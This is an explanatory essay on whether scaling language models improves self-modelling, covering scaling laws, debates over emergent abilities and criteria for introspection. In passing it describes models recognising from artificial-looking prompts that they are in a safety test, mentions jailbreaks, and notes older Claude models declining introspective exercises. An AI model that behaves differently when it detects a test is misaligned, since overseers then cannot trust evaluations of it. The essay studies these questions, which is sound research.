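# Whether scaling alone improves self-modelling in AI, and what scaling laws say about architectural change

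## Scaling, architecture and the argument in question

Scaling means building a neural network with more adjustable parts and training it on more data with more computing power. Self-modelling means that a system represents facts about itself, such as what it knows, how it tends to behave or what is happening inside it, and uses those facts in its answers or decisions. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become far more capable with scale, and researchers have found signs of self-modelling in some of them. Whether scale is the cause is an open question. A larger network with the same design and training method may come to model itself, or the ability may depend on a different kind of training or a different design. Self-modelling in this sense is a functional ability that experiments can test, whether or not language models are conscious.

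### How a language model is built and trained

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its parameters are the numbers set during training and fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, so they change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. The length of that list is the network's width. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the depth. Within each layer, an attention step brings information to each position from the positions before it, and a feedforward step then processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a probability for every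 possible next token. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) approximates the size of a large transformer as 12 × width² × depth parameters. The research models in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) range from 6 layers of width 512 to 36 layers of width 5,120. The formula gives about 19 million parameters for the smallest and 11.3 billion for the largest, very close to the true counts excluding the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. A bigger model is not always deeper. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while its 410-million-parameter model has 24.

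Training has two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to predict each next token in a vast body of text. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The developers first trained the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts, then applied reinforcement learning, using a separate model trained on preference data to score the answers. A common alternative to reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no scoring model and trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

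### The form of a scaling law

Pretraining pushes down a quantity called the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of the model's size, the amount of data or the compute. The best-known example comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

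L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters compared with that ideal. B/D^b is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

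With a = 0.34, a tenfold increase in parameters divides the parameter term by 10^0.34, or about 2.19, leaving about 46% of it. The term is 0.35 at 1 billion parameters, 0.16 at 10 billion and 0.07 at 100 billion. Each step reduces it by the same percentage, but the second absolute reduction is less than half the first. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because E and the data term do not change. With 300 billion training tokens, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the total loss from about 2.30 to 2.10.

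These figures have since been revised. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published plot and found that the fit was off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because the original paper had rounded its exponents. Their fit gives a = 0.35, b = 0.37 and E = 1.82. With these values, multiplying the parameters by ten reduces the parameter term to about 45% of its previous size, so the worked example still holds, although the data term changes substantially.

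### What "scaling alone" holds fixed

Scaling alone means increasing parameters, training data and compute while keeping the architecture family, data mix and training recipe fixed. Networks in one architecture family share a design and differ only in dimensions such as width and depth. The data mix is the proportion of web pages, code, books and so on. The recipe covers the training objective, the method for adjusting parameters and all of post-training. The recipe's rules have to stay fixed, but some of the numbers they set can change with model size. For example, larger networks usually need smaller adjustments at each step, and in Pythia the step size falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest.

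Raising the parameter count while holding the data constant is a different experiment from raising both. Every Pythia model read the same 300 billion or so tokens in the same order, so a difference between two models is easy to attribute to size. But the 70-million-parameter model had over 4,000 tokens per parameter, and the 12-billion-parameter model had about 25. In the formula, adding parameters alone shrinks only the parameter term, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^b however large the network becomes. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) also found that raising parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects, which a formula with two independent terms cannot express. A flat result from a suite like Pythia is therefore weaker evidence against scale than it looks.

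Parameter count can be a misleading measure of scale. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, but Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks.

Released model families are seldom examples of scaling alone, because their developers want each size to be as good as possible for its cost. The Chinchilla result suggests that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train small models far past that ratio so that they are cheap to run. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 per parameter, and the 27-billion-parameter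 model on 14 trillion, or roughly 520 per parameter.

The training method often changes with size too. In Gemma 2, the 27-billion-parameter model learned from text in the ordinary way, while the two smaller ones learned by distillation, imitating the probabilities a larger model assigned to possible next tokens. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model and then distilling from that model and a 70-billion-parameter one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the flagship models and distillation for the small ones, which took a tenth of the computing time.

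Sometimes the design changes as well. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that differ in design. The smallest have extra lookup tables at every layer, one takes in raw images and sound without the separate encoders the others use, and another activates only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. All of them are still transformers. For the strongest closed models, even the size is unknown, and a ranking in the same report leaves the parameter count of Claude Fable 5 blank.

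These differences could bias a comparison of self-modelling in either direction. A small model that learned by imitating a large one may have picked up how the large one talks about itself, which would hide an effect of size. A flagship may describe itself better only because it had richer post-training, which would look like an effect of size. Developers also directly influence how models describe themselves. The Gemma 2 team removed examples of "mistaken self-identification" from its post-training data, so that filter partly determines what those models say about their own identity.

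### The argument for scale

The case that growth is enough rests on four premises.

1. Loss keeps falling predictably as an architecture family grows.
2. Falling loss brings qualitatively new abilities.
3. Self-modelling is one of those abilities.
4. The architecture can represent what self-modelling needs.

If all four hold, a developer who wants a model with a new kind of self-knowledge needs only to build a larger one.

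The premise about loss has the best support, within limits. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters. The average error was about 5%, and their own formula, which lets parameters and data interact, reduced it to 0.7%. For a loss of about 2, a 5% error is 0.1, which is half the reduction from using ten times the parameters in the worked example above. On another group's larger set of runs, the two formulas did about equally well, with errors near 2.4%. So the loss is predictable, but the precision depends on the formula and on how far beyond the fitted runs it is extrapolated.

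Inferring abilities from loss is harder, because loss is an average over every token in the text and does not show which skills produced the improvement. Researchers also dispute whether new abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way that scaling could improve self-modelling. It concerns situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is in testing or in use. Berglund and colleagues expect that as models grow, their internal picture of the world will become more detailed. It will come to include language models, the companies that make them and the hardware they run on, because the training text describes them. A model could then plausibly also come to represent which of these systems it is, eventually, since this would make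 its picture more accurate. The paper allows that this last piece of knowledge might not help at all with predicting the next word. That leaves a gap in the argument, because pretraining rewards only next-word prediction.

The premise about architecture needs separate support for the more demanding forms of self-modelling. A network that has acquired an ability can evidently represent it, but experiments so far cover only a few modest forms of self-modelling in existing models. If no network of the family can compute some more demanding form, scaling will not produce it.

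### The rival view

On the rival view, scaling improves what a model already does, but a new kind of self-knowledge needs new training or a new architecture. This view is compatible with everything scaling laws show about loss.

The version of the argument that stresses training starts from Berglund and colleagues' own observation that pretraining rewards predicting human documents, not making accurate statements about the model. A larger model with the same objective might therefore just get better at writing what a person, or a fictional computer, would say about itself. Post-training with human feedback does reward accurate statements about the model, but it uses only a small share of the total data, and Berglund and colleagues think it unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires there. The model may have to acquire knowledge about itself in pretraining, even if post-training rewards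 it for using that knowledge accurately.

The architectural version of the argument concerns how information moves. In a standard transformer, activations pass upward through the layers, and what the top layers compute can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes. A network with feedback connections, or with a component built to monitor the rest, would not have that restriction. Whether the restriction matters depends on how much of its own processing a model needs to access to model itself, and adding layers might partly compensate for it.

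A new architecture might also change the scaling law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports evidence that the move from an older design, the LSTM, to transformers changed the exponent, while Liu and Gore argue that changes to current designs affect only the coefficients. Both claims concern how efficiently a model learns to predict text, and getting better at that doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging itself.

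### Representing, learning and reporting

Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from conflating three questions: whether the network can represent the information, whether training makes it do so, and whether the model reports it. Suppose a user asks a model for the birthplace of an obscure composer. For the model to warn that its answer may be wrong, some setting of its parameters must let the network compute a signal of its likely error. Training must reach such a setting, and the model must use the signal when it writes its answer.

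Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation of their formula helps to separate what a transformer can represent from what it learns. They consider the set of all functions that transformers with N parameters can compute. The set grows with N, and at some size it may include networks that model themselves in the required way. However, training selects from the set by next-token loss. If a network without a self-model predicts text just as well, nothing in pretraining favours a network with one.

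The gap between what a model represents and what it reports can be large. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge, tested how well three language models ranked possible answers, scoring the answers either from a model's internal activity or from its observable outputs. The internal scores revealed more knowledge in every case, by a relative average of 40%. The study covered facts about the world, but the same could hold for a model's knowledge of itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model could in principle introspect without showing it in its responses. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Variants with the same size and pretraining, but with post-training against refusals, did better.

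A model can also report more about itself than it internally represents. For example, it may correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training data included that description, without using any information about its own workings.

A comparison between model sizes is hard to interpret without knowing which of these gaps it reflects. If a large model warns of its errors and a small one does not, the small model may be unable to compute the signal needed for such warnings, in which case it needs to be larger. It may be able to compute the signal but never have had a reason to learn it, in which case better training could supply the ability at the same size. Or the signal may already be there, in which case a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, could find it even though the small model's answers stay as confident as before.

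## When a gain from scale counts as qualitative

The second premise of the argument for scale is that a lower loss brings qualitatively new abilities, and researchers mean several things by "qualitative". A gain may be sharp, with scores that stay flat over a range of model sizes and then rise steeply. It may be impossible to predict from smaller models. The larger model may have a new mechanism and reach its answers in a different way. Or the ability may be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

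A gain can have any one of these properties without the rest. An all-or-nothing score can rise steeply while the model improves steadily, and the rise is then easy to calculate in advance. A slow, steady rise can still end higher than anyone forecast. A model can switch to a new method at a size where the old and new methods score the same. And if theory proves that a task needs at least three layers, we know in advance that every two-layer network will fail and that some deeper network may succeed.

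### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They added that such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from small models, and that as scale increases, scores stay near chance at first and then rise well above it. None of these criteria requires the larger models to use a new mechanism.

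"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" drew on published results for five model families. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

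One of their cases, Word in Context, bears on the choice between scale and architecture. It tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. GPT-3 scored at chance even at 175 billion parameters when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suspected the cause was its design, which reads text in only one direction, or the training objective that goes with it. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design and rose above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so scale was enough to overcome the suspected architectural limit.

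Other cases point the opposite way, because the size at which an ability appears can move when a model's design, data or training changes. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, even though PaLM had also used less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and design details, such as splitting numbers into digits, may explain the difference, but nobody had tested which of them mattered. In an early experiment, training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

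The paper's list of emergent abilities includes one form of self-knowledge, a model's ability to predict which questions it will answer correctly. The entry gives a threshold of 52 billion parameters, the size at which the first of two methods began to outperform the second. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The second used the probability the model gave to the correct option compared with the alternatives. Two steadily rising curves can cross without either bending, so this result does not show that self-knowledge itself appeared at that size.

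### How a metric can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered another explanation for the jumps. Suppose that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls smoothly as a model grows. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token, so that probability, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly as well. If an answer counts as correct only when all k of its tokens are correct, and success on one token is independent of success on the others, the score is p^k.

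For an answer of ten tokens, the score is p^10:

| Probability that each token is right | Answers with all ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors on each token are independent, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% raises its exact-match score from 0.1% to only 11%. The next 15 percentage points of per-token accuracy raise the score to 60%. A small test makes the contrast look even greater, because a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get nothing right on 100 questions and so will seem to lack the ability altogether.

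Multiple-choice accuracy can misrepresent progress even when the answer is a single token. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, its score on that question goes from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

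They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in small image networks that improved steadily, by giving a point only when a network got several images in a row right.

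These results show that the choice of metric can produce a steep curve, but not that it produces every steep curve. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Their formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is false. The main question is whether p, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly with scale. If it jumps at some model size, a smoother metric will show the jump too.

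Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The two-option example above partly answers that objection, because classification accuracy also gives no partial credit.

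Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticise the replacement metrics because counting wrong tokens may reward answers that look right rather than progress in arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that the graph with extra test data has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They cite four tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which Wei and colleagues found jumps even with partial credit. The translation case is weak support if it rests on BLEU, the standard translation score. Schaeffer and colleagues showed by simulation that BLEU is itself a steep metric, even though it gives partial credit.

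*Agentic Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, still sets out the two positions side by side.

### Errors that compound over steps

The same arithmetic applies to tasks with several steps of reasoning. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, gave 20 models two sets of 50 questions. One set was about dates. In a typical question, someone's birthday is two days before a named Korean holiday, and the model has to give the lunar date three days after the birthday. It must recall the date of the holiday, count back, count forward and convert the result to the lunar calendar. In the other set, the model had to infer a person's zodiac sign from clues about age and forms of address. GPT-4o, as the judge, identified the first wrong step in each answer.

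Most of the smaller models had final scores at or near zero, while the strongest scored far higher. Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results of all but the top five models. The lines predicted how the top five would do on every step except the last. Since the last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, they concluded that the jump probably came from errors accumulating over the steps.

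Their step-by-step results support this conclusion better for one set of questions than for the other. In the zodiac set, the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 each got 14 of the 50 questions right up to the last step, then finished 6, 8 and 10 of them correctly, a steady improvement. In the date set, the last step is the conversion to the lunar calendar. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 15 questions right up to that step and finished only 2. DeepSeek-V3 got 20 right up to that step and finished 16, while OpenAI's o1-mini got 16 and finished none. If compounding explained everything, models that had come equally far would have similar chances on the last step, but some could evidently do the conversion while others mostly could not. The individual figures are rough because there are so few questions. The models also differ in developer, data and training,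 so this is not a test of scaling alone.

Many tests of self-modelling also have several steps. Suppose a model has to notice a change in its own activations, identify it and report it in a required format. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it passes about 13% of the trials. At 90% per step, it passes about 73%. An experimenter who records only the final result could mistake better formatting for a new ability to introspect.

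### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that did not depend on an all-or-nothing metric. They trained more than 30 transformers with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, keeping the data mix, tokenization and architecture fixed. They tested the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks throughout training. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of math word problems and its Chinese translation), all three models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually.

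Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve earlier, but before the threshold it improved only towards 0.75, which is chance performance. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about which answers are right, so the early improvement does not support Schaeffer and colleagues.

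They read the earlier LaMDA result in the same way. On the four tasks where the Brier score had made the jumps disappear, they calculate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. This calculation depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, but the general point that a continuous metric has to be interpreted against the task's baseline does not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also argues for this point.

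In these experiments, models with equal loss had about equal scores, whatever their size. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. A threshold in size is then a by-product. As an illustration, suppose an ability needs a loss of 2.2 and the original Chinchilla formula holds. With 300 billion training tokens, a model would need about 2.5 billion parameters to reach that loss. With 3 trillion tokens, it would need only about 0.8 billion. (Losses on different bodies of text are not comparable, so these numbers do not predict anything about MMLU.)

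This is good evidence that falling loss can bring an ability that was absent before. It is weaker evidence for making models larger, because a smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss. The evidence is also narrow, because only the three main runs show the climb after the threshold. The 28 smaller runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal ability once the data changes. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

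Other evidence on sharpness is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The models memorised almost none of the biographical facts until model size, or the share of biographies, passed a certain threshold. The change was visible in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions, although some curves rose and fell in waves. But their method pools models from many developers, so the pooled curve could look smooth even if each model family had its own threshold at a different size.

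### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most scaling curves have one training run at each model size. A run's result depends partly on its random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the seed's effect by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and testing them on 40-digit numbers.

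At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that largely could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. Depending on the seeds, a curve with one run per size could show a sudden jump or a steady climb. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

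Suppose the chance that a model acquires some ability is 20% at 1 billion parameters, 50% at 3 billion and 80% at 10 billion. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 32% chance of seeing only the smallest fail, and the same chance of seeing only the largest succeed. It would report a threshold between 1 and 3 billion in the first case and between 3 and 10 billion in the second, although the actual probability has no threshold in either range.

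Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain large models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news and MMLU questions mixed in different proportions. They made 80 versions for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's versions formed two clusters. One scored near zero and failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of the larger model scored around chance or better. The smaller model's versions did too once MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the data, so more relevant data could substitute for a larger model.

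This experiment is closer to real language models than the addition task, but resetting the top of a trained network is not the same as training one from scratch, and much of what the successful runs recovered was only the answer format. Still, the result complicates the findings about loss, because the runs formed a single smooth cluster in training loss but split in ability. A model's average loss may therefore not show whether it has acquired a particular skill.

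The same caution applies to tests of self-modelling. One experiment tested whether models could locate concepts that researchers had injected into their activations. Performance jumped between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but one model at each size is not enough to show whether the jump was due to size, training or the random seed.

In the addition experiments, scale also had an effect that luck does not explain. With other dimensions fixed, successful runs appeared only once the network had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) per layer. One-layer networks were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so anyone estimating it from a single curve would have put it in the wrong place.

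### New mechanisms and minimum depth

None of these scores measure how a model reaches its answers, which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think is what matters for emergence. Berti and colleagues adopt their argument. In physics, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas without tracking every molecule. By analogy, a new ability would count as emergent if a few variables inside the network explained the behaviour without the details of individual parameters. Berti and colleagues suggest asking whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit is enough to predict the behaviour. Researchers have begun to find such circuits for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested in this way.

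A change of mechanism could easily leave a benchmark average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. If seven of ten models scored 100% and three scored 0%, the average would also be 70%, even though each model was following a rule. The six-layer results are behavioural evidence for a new method, but they don't identify the circuit.

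The clearest case of an ability that is absent and then appears comes from theory. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The author presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage account, and it is one, because a network that is too shallow cannot solve the problem whatever metric is used. However, the limit is on depth, so adding parameters by widening the layers would not remove it.

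### Measuring a qualitative gain in self-modelling

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise. Some abilities stay at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, and some need a minimum depth. A sharp rise in a score is much weaker evidence of a qualitative change, because it can result from the choice of metric, the number of steps or the random seed. Whether a gain was unpredictable depends on what the forecasters measured. A new mechanism would be the most substantial kind of qualitative change, but researchers have seldom compared models of different sizes to look for one.

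To show that self-modelling improves sharply, a study would need several closely spaced model sizes from one family and several seeds at each size. It would also have to record the probability of the correct self-report, the result of each step, and the score a model could get without any self-knowledge. That baseline can be surprisingly good. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 100% confidence has an average squared error of 0.40. If it always reported 60% instead, the error would fall to 0.24, although its confidence would still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

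To claim that a gain was unpredictable, researchers need to forecast the larger model's performance from the smaller models, with a stated margin of error, before anyone tests the larger one. They should use the best available forecasting method, since accuracy can stay flat even when a finer measure would show progress.

To show that a larger model has a new mechanism, researchers would have to find the internal signal that a self-report depends on and change it. If the model's stated confidence depends on a signal of its likely error, changing that signal should change the confidence but leave the answer mostly the same. Researchers would then have to look for the same signal in smaller models, which may contain it without using it in their self-reports.

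A low score alone does not show that small models lack an ability. Experimenters would also need to try different prompts and seeds, train the models further on the ability, and probe their activations. They would also need to train a small model for longer on the same data mix until its loss matched the larger model's. If the two then modelled themselves equally well, the lower loss would account for the gain. If the larger model still did better across seeds, size would contribute something that the loss does not capture.

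## What self-modelling means and what a test of it must show

The term "self-modelling" covers at least five abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. The third premise of the argument for scale treats them as a single ability.

1. A model may know whether it knows an answer. It says it is 90% sure of a country's capital and 20% sure of a village's population, and over many questions it is right about as often as it predicts.
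2. It may know facts about itself. Claude, for instance, may correctly give its name, its version and the company that made it.
3. It may predict its own behaviour. It says it would take the safer of two bets, and later, when someone offers the bets, it does.
4. It may recognise its situation. From an artificial-looking prompt, it works out that it is in a safety test and not talking to a customer.
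5. It may report its internal states. It says it is considering two answers, and its activations do represent both.

Benchmarks often mix these abilities. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the Situational Awareness Dataset as testing whether models can state facts about themselves, pick out text they wrote, and identify the setting they are running in. A larger model could score higher overall by improving at any one of these.

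### Why the abilities can come apart

The five abilities depend on different information. If a developer adds the model's name and version to the prompt, the model will answer questions about its version correctly, but its confidence in other answers will remain as unreliable as before. Recognising a test depends on clues in the text. A model can report an internal state only if that state influences the words that describe it.

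Even a model's ability to tell whether it knows an answer has separable parts. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) treats well-calibrated token probabilities as rudimentary, implicit self-knowledge, distinct from an explicit statement of how sure the model is. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism for judging "do I know this entity?" appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. If so, a model could recognize a name without having any facts about it to retrieve, and would then claim knowledge it lacks.

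Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a gap between acting on a preference and describing it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences. One character, for example, gave fixed weights to the noise, price and other features of washing machines. Partway through training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it gave when asked correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. After more training on choices alone, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

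Models also rank differently on different tests of self-prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models. Llama 3.3 70B was the best at predicting both a particular word of its own reply and the decision it would reach after reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast was third from last at predicting its decisions, but clearly the best at working out which of five similar questions had led to one of its answers. A model's general ability may not predict how well it models itself either. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models' reasoning ability did not correlate with how well they judged the difficulty of a task, even in simple reading comprehension.

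*What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023) describes a range of possible designs, from a single introspective mechanism to many uncoordinated ones. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation of the results from Claude models is a set of narrow circuits, each supporting one introspective ability. If so, each circuit could appear at a different model size, or only with particular training, so evidence that scale improves one ability is weak evidence that it improves the others.

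### Lindsey's four criteria

A model can describe itself correctly for the wrong reason. Lindsey therefore counts a description of an internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the description must be true. Models often fail here, for example when they explain a calculation by describing a method they did not use.

The second is grounding. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Repeating a correct self-description from the training data is not enough.

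The third is internality, meaning that the causal path must not run through text the model has already written. If a user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its rules), the model may detect this from its own strange replies. That is useful, but anyone else reading the conversation could detect it too.

The fourth requirement is metacognitive representation. The model must register that it is in the state before it finishes reporting it. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating it to say "love". The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model recognised nothing about its state until it had produced the word.

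Lindsey tested for such representations indirectly, by asking questions that take an extra step to answer, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. The extra step is needed because an impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct answer to such a question does not settle whether a model introspects. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold. It would detect alterations reliably, through an internal causal path, without monitoring the state as such. They draw on the distinction between ordinary computer programs, which use the values in memory, and reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every answer a language model gives depends on its activations, including answers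 that don't count as introspection, such as whether a film review is positive. They therefore want evidence about the model's internal organisation as well as its answers.

The threshold rule might be enough for a developer who only wants an alarm, but it would be poor evidence that larger models gain a new kind of self-knowledge, because networks learn all sorts of detectors without modelling themselves. Still, Lindsey's criteria have become a working standard. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four, and its experimenters know the right answer on every trial because they decide whether and where to alter the activations.

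Grounding is hard to establish because, as *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* points out, an intervention can change both a state and the report of it without the report depending on the state. For example, developers might train a model to take risky bets and find that it describes itself as a risk-taker. That description may depend on the tendency the model acquired, or the training may have produced the bets and the description separately.

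Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for a shared cause of the models' choices and their descriptions of their preferences. They made 32 pairs of models in which both members chose well but only one described its preferences accurately, then estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to describing. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical. This is evidence of grounding that does not depend on reading the models' reports, but so far it comes from one narrow task.

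Only reports of internal states need to meet all four criteria. A model can correctly state its own version number because someone gave it that information. Lindsey reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and prefers terms such as "self-knowledge" and "self-modelling" for a model's predictions of its own behaviour.

### A poem and a temperature setting

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a looser, "lightweight" definition. Under this definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

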